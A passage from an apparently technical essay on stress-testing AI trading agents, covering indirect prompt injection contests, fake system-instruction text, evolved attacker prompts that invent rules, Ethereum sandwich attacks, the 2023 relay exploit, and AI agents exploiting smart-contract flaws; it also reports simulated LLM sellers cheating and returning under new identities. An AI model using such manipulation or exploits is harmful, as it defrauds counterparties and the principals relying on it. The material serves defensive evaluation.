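Marro hopes to extend the method to groups of 10, 100 or 1,000 agents, but results from human groups suggest this may be difficult. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that binding rules almost never formed in groups of eight or twelve, because fewer people were willing to be bound and those who were couldn't agree unanimously. Group size alone explains some of this. If each party independently approves a contract with 90% probability, four parties all approve it 66% of the time and twelve only 28%. With 1,000 agents, the contract would pass only 37% of the time even if each approved it with 99.9% probability. Tests with large groups should therefore include contracts that take effect without everyone's signature.

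### What a refusal means

An agent that refuses a contract in one cell may be right to refuse, or it may trust the enforcement or its partner too little. We can usually tell which by comparing its choices across cells. The table shows what four kinds of agent would do in four conditions when their partner is as self-interested as they are.

| | Perfect enforcement | p = 0.9, F = 4, c = 0.2 | p = 0.9, F = 4, c = 1.2 | p = 0.1, F = 4, c = 0.2 |
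|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judges correctly** | signs | signs | refuses | refuses |
| **Trusts too much** | signs | signs | refuses | signs |
| **Trusts too little** | signs | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| **Ignores the terms** | signs | signs | signs | signs |

An agent that refuses even under perfect enforcement probably doesn't understand the contract. Refusing the sound contract in the second column lowers an agent's payoff by 0.6, but signing the weak one in the last column and then shipping while the partner withholds leaves it with −0.4 instead of 1, a loss of 1.4.

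Too little trust can look like prudence when enforcement is weak. In the experiment by Bohnet and colleagues, when the court enforced only one broken contract in ten (p = 0.1), first movers declined 203 of 414 possible contracts in the last six rounds with changing partners. Second movers kept 63% of the contracts they received, so entering one earned about $1.07 on average, compared with 50 cents for staying out. Some first movers may have declined because they disliked the risk of ending up with 20 cents. A tester can rerun the deal with an AI agent and tell it that 63% of partners keep such contracts. If the agent now signs, it had underestimated its partners, but if it still refuses, it has either miscalculated or is avoiding risk that its instructions told it to accept.

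## Adding opponents who attack the commitment

Suppose an escrow service handles 100 deals, 99 of them worth $5,000 and one worth $500,000. In one deal it loses the evidence, and the party relying on that evidence loses the full amount. If the deal is random, the average loss is $9,950. If an attacker chooses the deal, the loss is $500,000. The service fails in 1% of deals either way, so a tester who recorded only the failure rate would miss a fifty-fold difference in the damage.

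Unlike accidents, attackers also respond to defences, and a fixed list of faults can't reproduce that response. If the service starts keeping a second copy of the evidence for large deals, an attacker may instead target the clerk who enters the delivery dates.

### What an attacker can target

| Target | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The other party's judgement | A supplier falsely tells the hospital's agent that the rules penalise slow decisions | The agent signs a deal that is worse than refusing |
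| The wording of the deal | The clinic promises to pay on "satisfactory" delivery | p falls, because a breach is harder to prove |
| The judge or mediator | A party submits false evidence or pays the clerk | p falls or q rises |
| Identities and reputations | A cheat returns under a new name or writes its own reviews | Losing future business no longer deters breach |
| Message timing | A supplier answers before its rivals, or holds up a payment until the deadline has passed | The agent takes a worse offer, or an honest party pays a penalty |
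| A party's loyalty | A competitor pays the clinic to walk away | B rises |

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents that trade, warns that several hostile agents may coordinate in ordinary language, which is harder to detect than coordination between conventional trading programs. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, proposes a separate field for threats that arise or worsen when agents interact, which testing each agent alone would miss.

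Agents can also find such weaknesses while trading. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated sellers built on language models. In a market with reputation scores but no escrow, counterfeits made up 26% of listings, and sellers returned under new identities about 11 times per run. A probe of the sellers' thinking always detected the idea of cheating and then leaving the market, and detected the idea of returning under a new name 63% of the time. Escrow suppressed the cheating that depended on the market ending soon.

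### Running the attack

Before the test begins, the tester should write down the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget.

An attacker's goal determines which attacks make sense. A dishonest supplier wants to profit from the deal, so it won't spend $500 to steal $400. A competitor that wants the deal to collapse may be willing to spend a lot even if it gains nothing from the deal itself. Attackers might know only the public rules, or also the defender's past deals, its model or its full instructions. Testing more than one level of knowledge is useful because a defence that depends on secret instructions will fail once somebody leaks them.

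The attack budget covers money, messages, identities and computation. If the attack consists of persuasion, the tester can also vary its intensity to find the level at which an agent gives in. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow rules under social pressure, graded from 0 to 5. A level 0 request is neutral, while a level 5 request combines orders from a superior, an urgent deadline and a personal appeal over several paragraphs.

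The attacker then needs many rounds to learn. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to do this. A program starts with a few sets of instructions for the attacking agent and writes variants of each. Every variant plays several games against the same defender. The program keeps the variants that earned the most, writes new variants of those, and repeats. Nobody has to define an attack or label a transcript, because the program selects variants only by the attacker's profit.

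Some attackers should stay hidden from the defender's developers until the final test. Otherwise the developers may defend only against attacks they have seen. The hidden attackers should differ from the familiar ones in more than wording, for example by using another model or another target from the table.

#### Plotting loss against budget

The last step is to plot the defender's average loss at each budget. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what such a curve looks like. It reports a large public competition in which people hid instructions in emails, files and web pages that an agent would read during a task. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models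 and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker's chance of getting through at least once would be:

| Attempts | At a 0.5% success rate | At an 8.5% success rate |
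|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Multiplying these figures by the loss from one successful attack gives the loss curve. A tester would probably see no successful attack on the first model in ten attempts, but would almost certainly see at least one in a thousand.

Real attempts aren't independent, and Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. An expert would need fewer attempts than the number in the table, and a beginner would need more. Participants could also see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, information that real attackers often wouldn't have. But each attempt gave them only one turn. They could read the agent's answer and start again with a new version, but they couldn't build up an attack over a longer conversation.

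### Why a pass at low stakes doesn't carry over

Suppose an attack costs 50 and would gain the attacker 40 on an ordinary deal. An attacker that wants a profit won't attempt it, so the test records no losses. On a deal ten times as large, the same attack gains 400, a profit of 350, even though the agent and its defences haven't changed. The first test showed only that the attack was unprofitable at the original deal size. It becomes profitable once deals are more than a quarter larger.

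This assumes that the attack costs the same on the larger deal. That is roughly true of writing a misleading message, but a clerk may demand a larger bribe to falsify a larger delivery. If the cost also rose tenfold, to 500, the attack would still lose money. The tester therefore has to find out which costs grow with the deal.

Small deals aren't safe either if the attacker can reuse the attack, because the payoff depends on the total value the attack can reach before somebody stops it. An attack that costs 50 to develop and then works on two ordinary deals gains 80. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models.

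The same reasoning applies when an attack only sometimes works. If each attempt costs $1, a successful attack costs about $200 on average against a model where 0.5% of attempts succeed, and about $12 against a weaker model where 8.5% do. An attacker who gains $40 from a success would therefore profit on average only against the weaker model, while one who gains $400 would profit against both.

In a simulation, the tester can avoid the problem by running the attack whether or not it is profitable. The tester should report the attack's cost and success rate so that readers can calculate how large a deal must be for the attack to be profitable. Some runs should still use large deals, because the defender may also behave differently when more money is at stake. A $10 check that is wasteful on a small order may be worthwhile on a large one, and a good agent will start to make it.

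### What hostile counterparties have achieved

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents order meals or hire contractors for customers. The agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay. To test manipulation, the researchers added one of five kinds of misleading text to a business's description: fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and a mild and a strong version of text posing as system instructions. They also tested an honest version. They ran each experiment five times and measured how many payments the manipulative business received.

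Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of the tactics, although the strong fake instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse, and often sent all of their payments to the manipulative business when given the fake instructions.

Arriving first helped an offer more than any of these texts did against the best models. Agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Even in its most balanced results, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business could therefore win customers from better or cheaper rivals just by answering quickly, and a filter for manipulative text would not catch this.

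Claude resisted these five texts, but the businesses never changed them in response to failure, so the result doesn't show whether Claude would resist a business that kept trying. Microsoft later reported that single malicious messages spread through larger networks of agents, where even GPT-5 struggled.

#### Attackers that learn from their profits

Wang and colleagues used attackers that did keep trying. In their bargaining game, two players divide 100 points, and each has costs of 30 if they reach a deal, which leaves 40 to share. Both get zero if they don't agree. GPT-5.2 played the attacker, first with its initial instructions and then with the most profitable ones that the search had found. The table gives averages over 20 games. Its last column shows what the defender earned after "hardening", in which the researchers showed the defending model its worst games, asked it to write a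 short list of lessons, and added those lessons to its instructions.

| Defender | Attacker's gain before search | Attacker's gain after search | Defender's gain after search | Defender's gain once hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
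| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the two sides split the gain almost evenly, and from those results alone all six models would have looked like competent bargainers. After the search, every defender lost points on average, although it could have scored zero by refusing. The same pattern appeared in a trading game and a game about funding a shared project. In a sealed-bid auction, the trained attackers often won while paying very little.

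In most of the successful messages, the attacker invented constraints, created urgency or misdescribed the rules, which didn't look like hacking. For example, the attacker claimed that the game calculated gains differently or punished haggling. Commitments are vulnerable to this kind of attack because an agent has to understand what it is signing. A tester can let the agent look up the official rules at any time and record whether it checks them when its partner describes them differently.

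Hardening helped a lot, but the improvement was measured against the same attackers whose games supplied the lessons. Wang and colleagues say they repeated the search against the hardened models, which mostly held up again, though a minority of cases needed further rounds of training. Results against attackers not used in training would be more convincing.

Plain stubbornness can also be effective. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against sellers that begged, insulted them or refused to budge. GPT-5.4 earned a reward of 0.38 against the begging seller, 0.13 against the insulting one and almost zero against the unyielding one. A much smaller model, trained on the financial results of its negotiations, earned 0.70, 0.50 and 0.12. Training made the buyer much more resistant to begging and insults, but it still earned little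 against the unyielding seller.

### Attackers that don't really attack

Tests most often give false reassurance when the attacker is too weak or too cooperative. In one preliminary experiment, ten language-model agents spent 30 rounds choosing how to invest shared resources, through direct votes, elected representatives or votes they could delegate. The researchers told some agents to act as saboteurs, reducing the group's resources while appearing reasonable, and varied their share from 0 to 90%. The saboteurs drifted towards cooperation despite their instructions, and group decisions broke down only when saboteurs made up a very large share of the group. This is more likely because many saboteurs had stopped sabotaging than because voting is robust to attack.

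Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, set up a barter market of 18 agents built on DeepSeek-V3 and introduced up to 16 attackers over 200 rounds. Of eight market designs, a free mediator that carried out trades for both sides did best against simple scripted cheats. Ng and Shen then replaced the cheats with language-model attackers, whose instructions they rewrote six times. With the first version, the honest agents' total gain rose by 14%, apparently because the attackers served as extra trading partners. With the sixth, it fell by 13.3%, because the attackers flooded the market with bait offers and combined true statements about past trades with accusations that nobody could check.

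Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not destroy it. The evidence for this is thin, because they ran each version only once and the best and worst results differ from the comparison run by about the same amount. The sixth version needs fresh runs, because picking the most damaging of six single runs tends to exaggerate the damage. The attackers arrived after the agents had voted on the mediator's rule, and nobody could bribe the mediator because it was part of the simulation. The test therefore didn't cover a corrupt mediator, which is Sun and colleagues' main worry.

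#### Getting a stronger attacker

A quick way to check an attacker is to test it on an agent with a known weakness, such as one that signs every contract. If the attacker can't exploit even that agent, its failure against a better one isn't evidence that the better one can resist attack. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) applies a similar rule to debates between models and includes an attacker only once it reliably argues for a wrong answer.

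In a simple game, a program can calculate the best attack. Schroeder de Witt describes the standard model from security research, in which a defender commits to a policy, often a randomized one, and the attacker then chooses the most profitable response. Researchers have deployed such a model at Los Angeles International Airport. In the shipping game, the program would choose to bribe the clerk for 0.3 rather than a party for just over 0.8.

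If the attacker also has to talk, one program can make the decisions while a language model writes the messages. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) builds its negotiating partners this way. The program sets every price and decides when to accept or walk away, and GPT-5.2 only puts those decisions into words, so its politeness can't soften the offer. However, a scripted attacker tries only the tactics its author thought of. Training an attacker to increase its profits, as Wang and colleagues did, can find tactics that nobody planned, but it may still miss some that an experienced person would try.

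The main reason to bring in human experts is that they can succeed where fixed attacks fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks adapted to each target broke 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts. Human contestants succeeded in every scenario where fixed attacks had failed.

Bounties give experts a reason to keep looking for attacks. Dziemian and colleagues offered $40,000 in prizes, less than $5 per successful attack, though people also take part for fun or reputation. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest with cash prizes. If an attack costs 50, a bounty of 40 may go unclaimed even though the attack works. An unclaimed bounty of 400 is better evidence of safety, but only if capable people knew about it and tried. Blockchains offer something like a permanent bounty, since anyone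 who breaks a contract can often keep the money.

### Defenders that refuse every deal

An agent can also pass an attack test by doing nothing. In Magentic Marketplace, Qwen3-14B paid manipulative businesses very little, but Bansal and colleagues explain that it often failed to complete any purchase. A chart of only these payments would make it look like one of the safest models.

Refusing some bad deals isn't enough either. Each deal brings the two sides 40 in total, and GPT-5.2 and its opponent averaged a combined 26 per game, which implies that they reached a deal in only 13 of the 20 attacked games. GPT-5.2 refused about a third of the time but still did far worse than an agent that always refused, because it lost about 20 in each deal it accepted.

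The averages for the hardened models are also hard to interpret. An average gain of 5 might come from an agent that always settles for 5, or from one that gains 20 from an even split in a quarter of the games and refuses the rest. The second agent might turn down honest partners, so the hardened agents need to be tested with them too.

To score safety and gains together, a tester can measure how much better off the agent is than if it had refused everyone:

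(1 − h) × a × G − h × b × L

Here h is the share of partners that are hostile, a is the share of honest partners the agent deals with, and b is the share of hostile partners it deals with. G is the gain from an honest deal and L is the loss from a hostile one. In the worked example, the agent gains 0.6 from an honest deal compared with refusing, and loses 1.4 when a partner signs and then withholds its item.

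| Agent | Honest partners accepted | Hostile partners accepted | Score if 10% are hostile | Score if 40% are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Selective | 90% | 20% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Suspicious | 30% | 2% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Refuses everyone | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The selective agent does best in both markets, but ranking agents only by their losses to attackers would put the one that refuses everyone first and the suspicious one second. When only 10% of partners are hostile, even the agent that accepts everyone does better than the suspicious one.

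Zhao and colleagues similarly combine task success and rule-following in one score. Ng and Shen call a market design robust if honest agents still gain overall under the strongest attack. A market where nobody trades would fail this test, but the test is easy to pass. Even the worst of their eight designs passed it against the scripted cheats, though it produced less than half the total gain that mediation did. A stricter standard would also require honest agents to do better than they would under the same attack without the mechanism. Ng and Shen mention that comparison in their definition, but they ran the language-model attackers only in markets with mediation.

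Their contracts also show that protection against breach can make agents across a whole market too cautious. Agents made 2,717 trades when they could sign contracts with a penalty for breach, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. Honest agents also gained less in total with contracts. Some agents saw the penalty as a risk to themselves and turned the contracts down.

The share of hostile partners varies because attackers seek out the agents they gain most from attacking. An agent that accepts everyone may meet 10% hostile partners at first and 40% once attackers learn that it does, which would lower its score from 0.40 to −0.20. The tester can reproduce this by letting attackers choose which agent to approach.

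## Using blockchain records of attacks on commitments

People who can make real money by attacking a commitment will try attacks that a tester wouldn't think of. They have done this on public blockchains for years, and anyone can download the records. Sun and colleagues therefore proposed using blockchains as a "crypto-economic commitments sandbox" for testing how well agents coordinate.

Most of the examples come from Ethereum, which adds a block of transactions to its ledger about every 12 seconds. A transaction is a signed instruction, such as an order to swap dollars for ether. It usually waits in a public queue until a block producer adds it to a block, after which the sender can't withdraw it.

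Sun and colleagues point out that traders on a blockchain hand their decisions to programs, much as the owners of AI agents do. The programs commit in public and often face anonymous opponents, who can gain anything from a few dollars to many millions. The ledger also records balances, so a tester can work out who gained without relying on anyone's report.

### How the party that orders trades can profit from them

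Suppose a smart contract holds 1,000 ether and $2,000,000 in digital dollars. It trades one for the other at prices that keep the product of the two holdings constant. Ignoring fees, a trader who pays in $100,000 should get 47.6 ether, because 952.4 × 2,100,000 equals the original product. But while the order waits in the queue, a block producer can see it and place two trades of its own around it:

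| Order in the block | Pays | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Producer buys | $100,000 | 47.6 ether |
| Trader buys | $100,000 | 43.3 ether |
| Producer sells | 47.6 ether | $109,500 |

The producer's purchase raises the price, the trader's purchase raises it further, and the producer then sells at the higher price. The producer gains about $9,500, and the trader gets 4.3 ether less, worth about the same amount. This is called a sandwich attack. The profit someone can make by choosing, inserting and ordering transactions is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

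The trader can limit the loss by stating a minimum. If the order is void below 47 ether, the producer's maximum profit from a sandwich falls to about $1,400. But the order will also fail if the price has risen for reasons other than an attack, so a strict minimum makes the trader miss some good deals.

The trader in this example loses because the mediator saw the commitment before it took effect and could act on it. Nobody breaks a contract, so a proof that the smart contract's code ran correctly wouldn't help the trader. Sun and colleagues describe the same problem in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60, but an auctioneer who has read both can add a fake bid of 99 and collect 99. To detect this, a tester has to compare each party's payoff with what it would have got from a mediator that couldn't look ahead or insert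 trades.

Firms called searchers, rather than block producers, usually look for these opportunities, and they pay to have their trades placed. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes how searchers first outbid one another with public fees and then increasingly moved to private channels such as Flashbots. The move reduced network traffic but concentrated block production among fewer parties.

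#### How much money is involved

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) was an early systematic measurement of this kind of trading. Later totals vary widely. *SoK: The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value*, a 2026 survey, cites a study of more than 11 million Ethereum blocks that found $18.41 million in profits from front-running. It also cites a newer estimate by Chi and colleagues of about $675 million before September 2022, when Ethereum replaced its miners with validators.

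The two figures measure different things. The larger one includes arbitrage, where a searcher profits from a price difference between exchanges, often without making any trader worse off, so it doesn't measure the amount taken from victims. Chi and colleagues also argue that earlier methods missed some cases and counted others wrongly. Individual incidents are more useful than these totals for choosing a test's attack budget, because they show what one attacker stood to gain from one commitment.

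Traders who hide their trades from the public queue still rely on a mediator. Services such as Flashbots Protect and MEV Blocker send trades directly to the firms that assemble blocks, which shifts the risk to a few third parties, according to BTC-Echo's *Ethereum*, a German news report. *No Place to Hide* (2026) analyses sandwich attacks on trades protected in this way. It cites a 2025 report that Jito, which runs a system for ordering trades on the Solana blockchain, had banned 15 more validators after data suggested widespread sandwich attacks.

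### The relay exploit of April 2023

In April 2023, somebody used the same kind of advance knowledge to attack the sandwich bots. Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023) explains MEV-Boost, the system involved. A validator due to propose a block can sell the job of filling it to specialist firms called builders. But a builder can't safely show its block to the validator first, because the validator could copy the profitable trades and keep the proceeds.

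A third party called a relay therefore holds the block. The validator signs the block's header, which identifies the block without revealing its contents. By signing, the validator commits to publishing a block it hasn't read. The relay then releases the contents.

A validator that signs two blocks for the same turn loses part of its deposit and its place in the network. Builders had a second protection because the relay publishes the agreed block immediately, so a validator that tries to substitute its own block starts competing late for other validators' votes.

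The relay in this case checked that the signature was genuine but not that the signed header was valid. The operators of one validator had baited the public queue with eight orders that would accept any price. Several sandwich bots responded with large purchases timed to come just before these orders. When the validator's turn came, it signed a header that the network was bound to reject. The relay released the block's contents anyway. The network rejected the relay's block, so the validator's substitute had no competing block.

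The substitute block kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait orders with sales, which left the bots holding almost worthless tokens. Flashbots put the loss at about $20 million, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* put it at about $25 million.

#### What each side had committed to

The bots were meant to buy only if a large order followed and they could sell straight after it. But each purchase was a separate signed transaction that was valid without the large order or the sale, so it committed the bot to buy even if neither followed. The condition depended on the relay keeping the block sealed.

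The bots also relied on bait orders that weren't yet commitments. An order in the queue binds its sender only once a block includes it, and here the sender was about to choose what went into the block. A bot that asked who could still withdraw the order, and who would propose the next block, would have had a reason to stay out. (It might not have been able to find out, since nothing obliges a validator to trade under a recognisable name.)

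#### The penalty and the gain

According to BTC-Echo, the validator lost about 1 ether, then worth roughly $1,800. The gain was therefore at least 11,000 times the penalty. Better detection would not have helped, because the network caught the double signature and collected the penalty.

A larger penalty wouldn't have helped much either. A validator's standard deposit was 32 ether, or about $58,000, and even if the operators had lost all of it, they would still have gained nearly 350 times that amount. To deter this breach with a deposit alone, each validator would have had to put up more than 11,000 ether. On an ordinary block, where a substitute might gain less than 1 ether, the existing penalty would be enough. This is the kind of rare, hugely profitable breach that Sun and colleagues warn about, and it is very probably the $20 million incident they cite.

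Relays began releasing a block's contents only after successfully publishing the block, which restored their head start. None of the fixes that Flashbots lists raised the penalty.

While investigating, developers found that a validator could request the contents so late in its turn that the relay wouldn't have time to publish the block. Relays began refusing requests made more than 2 seconds into a turn. As a side effect, some honest validators missed their turns, so the relays moved the limit to 3 seconds. Flashbots notes that relays can't distinguish an honest late request from a malicious one. In the shipping game's terms, the 2-second limit raised the wrongful penalty rate q.

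Paradigm's *Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* adds that the patches contributed to a short period of instability on 6 April, when the network discarded more blocks than usual. A test of how agents recover from a breach should therefore also measure how much their repairs harm the honest parties. The test could also use the delays from this incident, in which nearly seven hours passed between the validator's request for a header and the first public report of the exploit, and a patch followed about four hours later.

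#### What the court decided

The network's built-in penalty was one ether, but in May 2024 US prosecutors also charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with wire fraud and with conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering. Their trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict because the jury couldn't agree. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers, so there will be no second trial.

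The argument was largely about what counts as a promise. At a hearing reported by DL News, prosecutors said the brothers had deceived others by replacing a bait purchase with a sale and by using an invalid signature. The defence answered that the bait orders contained no promise about the sequence of trades in the block.

Clarke found that the bait orders contained no promise to anyone and that the false header entries hadn't influenced the relay, which never checked them. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She did not rule on whether the conduct was moral or broke laws that the prosecutors hadn't invoked.

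Protos also reports that crypto lawyers welcomed the rejection of the prosecution's "honest validator" theory. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, an advocacy group, had worried that the theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators. It could have given legal force to unwritten expectations about how validators behave. After Clarke's decision, relays can't rely on charges of this kind for protection and have to protect themselves by technical means.

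The brothers received no legal penalty in the end, but nobody could have relied on that in April 2023, and they spent two and a half years facing prosecution. A tester who sets the penalty at 1 ether therefore leaves out part of the risk that a real operator would have weighed. The tester should state in the prompt whether legal penalties apply. Otherwise an agent may keep its commitment because it assumes it could be prosecuted.

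### Replaying a past block

A tester can turn such an incident into a test by copying the ledger as it stood just before the block and running the copy privately. The tokens on the copy are worthless, and nothing that happens there affects the public ledger.

The tester should first replay the original transactions unchanged and check that they produce the historical balances. If they don't, something is missing from the copy. The next step is to replace one participant with the agent under test, which should receive only the information that the participant had at the time. The 2023 exploit offers three roles:

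| Role | Decision | What happened in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich bot | Whether to sign a purchase that relies on someone else's pending order | Several bots signed and lost $20 million or more in total |
| Relay | When to release the block's contents | It released them after an incomplete check |
| Validator | Whether to publish the block it has signed for | It published a different one and lost about 1 ether |

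A bot that never trades would also avoid the trap, so the test needs ordinary blocks too, including some with harmless orders that look like the bait.

To test an agent in the validator's role, the tester can keep the penalty for breaking the commitment at 1 ether and vary the gain, say from 0.5 to 10,000 ether. If the agent publishes the agreed block when the gain is 0.5 ether but substitutes its own when the gain is 10,000, it is responding to the money. If it keeps its commitment at every gain, it may have a reason beyond the payoffs, or it may not have noticed that it could break the commitment. Asking it to calculate both outcomes in a separate run would help distinguish these explanations.

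The tester should then give each model both the attacking and the defending role. A model that exploits careless bots when it plays the validator may itself be careless when it plays a bot, and a single combined score would hide this. The tester should also run the same block with both the original and the patched relay. If the bots' losses disappear only with the patch, the protection came from the relay rather than from the agents' judgement.

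A more ordinary replay would use sandwiched swaps like the $100,000 one. The agent would act for the trader, choosing the minimum amount of ether to accept, the size of the order and whether to send it through a private channel. The tester would compare the ether the agent received with what the historical trader received, and count the orders that failed because the minimum was too high.

#### Opponents that can't respond

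The main weakness of a replay is that the historical opponents don't react to the agent. Suppose the agent splits the $100,000 swap into ten smaller ones. The original attacker sized the sandwich for a single large order, so replaying it unchanged might show the attacker losing money, although a real attacker would have adjusted. The tester then has to replace the old transactions with bots that respond to the agent. This makes the test more realistic but weakens the comparison with history, because the agent no longer faces the original trader's opponents.

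This problem is smallest in replays of a single block. In longer replays, the agent's first unusual trade changes prices, which would have changed what others did, so the later transactions on the ledger gradually become less realistic.

An agent may also avoid the bait because it has read about the 2023 exploit, which newspapers and technical blogs covered widely. Changing the names and amounts helps a little, but using an incident that happened after the model's training data ends helps more.

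### Searching for attacks that nobody made

Blockchain records contain only the attacks that somebody tried. Babel, Javaheripi and colleagues (2023) designed *Lanturn*, a program that searches for others. It starts from a past state of the ledger and repeatedly tries different combinations, amounts and orders of transactions, using the profit from each attempt to choose what to try next. It runs the actual smart contracts in simulation, so nobody has to describe how each one works.

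On historical data from large exchange and lending contracts, Lanturn rediscovered known strategies, found some undocumented ones and consistently found more value than real bots had extracted. Historical profits can therefore badly understate how much was at risk. A tester could use Lanturn's result as the attacker's potential gain when judging whether a penalty is large enough. But the search isn't exhaustive, so a profitable attack may exist even if Lanturn doesn't find one.

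Two newer benchmarks test whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in smart contracts. Code with such a flaw runs exactly as written but does something its users haven't agreed to.

*AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (Anthropic, 2025) describes **SCONE-bench**, a set of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Agents attack a private copy of each contract. Between them, ten models succeeded on 207 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

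Many of those attacks were public before the models' training ended. Of 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after 1 March 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19, for up to $4.6 million. The 56% success rate on these later cases was no lower than the rate on the whole set, which suggests that the models weren't mainly remembering published attacks.

The researchers also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, with simulated proceeds of $3,694. GPT-5's run cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, so an attacker would have made $218. If the run had cost half as much, the profit would have been almost $2,000. A contract that was safe because attacking it was unprofitable can therefore become unsafe as attacks get cheaper, even if its code and the money it holds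 stay the same.

**EVMbench**, published by OpenAI and Paradigm in February 2026, takes about 120 flaws from 40 security audits and separately tests how well agents detect them, repair them without breaking the contract, and exploit them on a private chain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% on exploitation, compared with 31.9% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. Agents did less well at detection and repair. A defender has to find every flaw and keep the contract working, while an attacker needs only one usable flaw, so a model that is equally good at attack and defence may still favour attackers.

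Newer models have appeared since both sets of results, so the scores are best treated as a minimum for what a well-equipped attacker can do now.

Neither benchmark tests commitment itself, because the agent doesn't depend on the contract it examines. A tester could add this by having a partner offer the agent a contract to sign. Half of the contracts would contain a flaw that lets the partner withdraw the agent's deposit, and the agent could pay for time to inspect the code. The results would show whether an agent that can find flaws thinks to look for them when its principal's money is at stake. If the agent finds a flaw, the tester can record whether it reports the flaw, asks for a correction, declines to sign or uses the flaw against its partner.

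### What the ledgers leave out

The participants in these records are mostly single-purpose scripts written by trading firms. They don't negotiate, explain themselves or misunderstand a sentence. A language-model agent that outperforms the bots of 2023 has shown that it can price a trade, but it may still be talked into a bad agreement.

A ledger also doesn't record intent. A validator may sign two blocks because its owner wants to cheat or because a backup machine came online by mistake, and the record looks the same in both cases. Late requests to the relays were ambiguous in the same way. A tester who counts every such event as an attack will overestimate how many participants are hostile.

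Failed attacks are even harder to count. Ethereum records transactions that ran and failed, but not attempts that never got into a block. Thirty successful attacks on a type of contract might come from 30 attempts or from 3,000, and the two cases would need very different defences. Private logs sometimes help. Miller (2023), in *Disclosure*, reports that the person behind the 2023 exploit wrote to developers on 21 April about a second strategy. Confirming that nobody had used it required the relay logs at Flashbots.

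The builder's original block poses a similar problem because it never became part of the ledger. A tester who downloads only the public history gets the substitute block, which contains the bots' purchases and the sales that caused the bots' losses. To replay the decision the bots faced, the tester also needs the bait orders and the bots' intended sales, from the relay or from someone who recorded the queue.

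Also, a ledger is a complete record of a deal only if everything exchanged is on it. In 2023 both sides of every trade were tokens, so the final balances show exactly who gained and who lost. For an order of sensor kits, the ledger would show only the payment and somebody's report of delivery.

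## Running trials with real money and goods

If a clinic's AI agent forfeits a $4,000 deposit, the clinic loses the money. The agent owns nothing and reads the same text whether or not anyone will pay, so replacing the points in a test with dollars doesn't by itself give it a new reason to keep a promise.

Real money gives principals a reason to instruct their agents carefully and gives attackers something to steal, and whoever runs the trial may have to cover the losses. With real goods, testers also don't have to invent people's preferences or the defects in the items. A live trial is therefore worth its extra cost mainly for studying delivery or how the people around the agent behave, since a simulation can test the agent's reasoning more cheaply.

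### A market in which one run counted

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market the company set up for 69 of its San Francisco employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and their answers became the instructions for a Claude agent. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, an office messaging service, without consulting anyone. Each participant had $100 to spend and afterwards received a gift card for that sum, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

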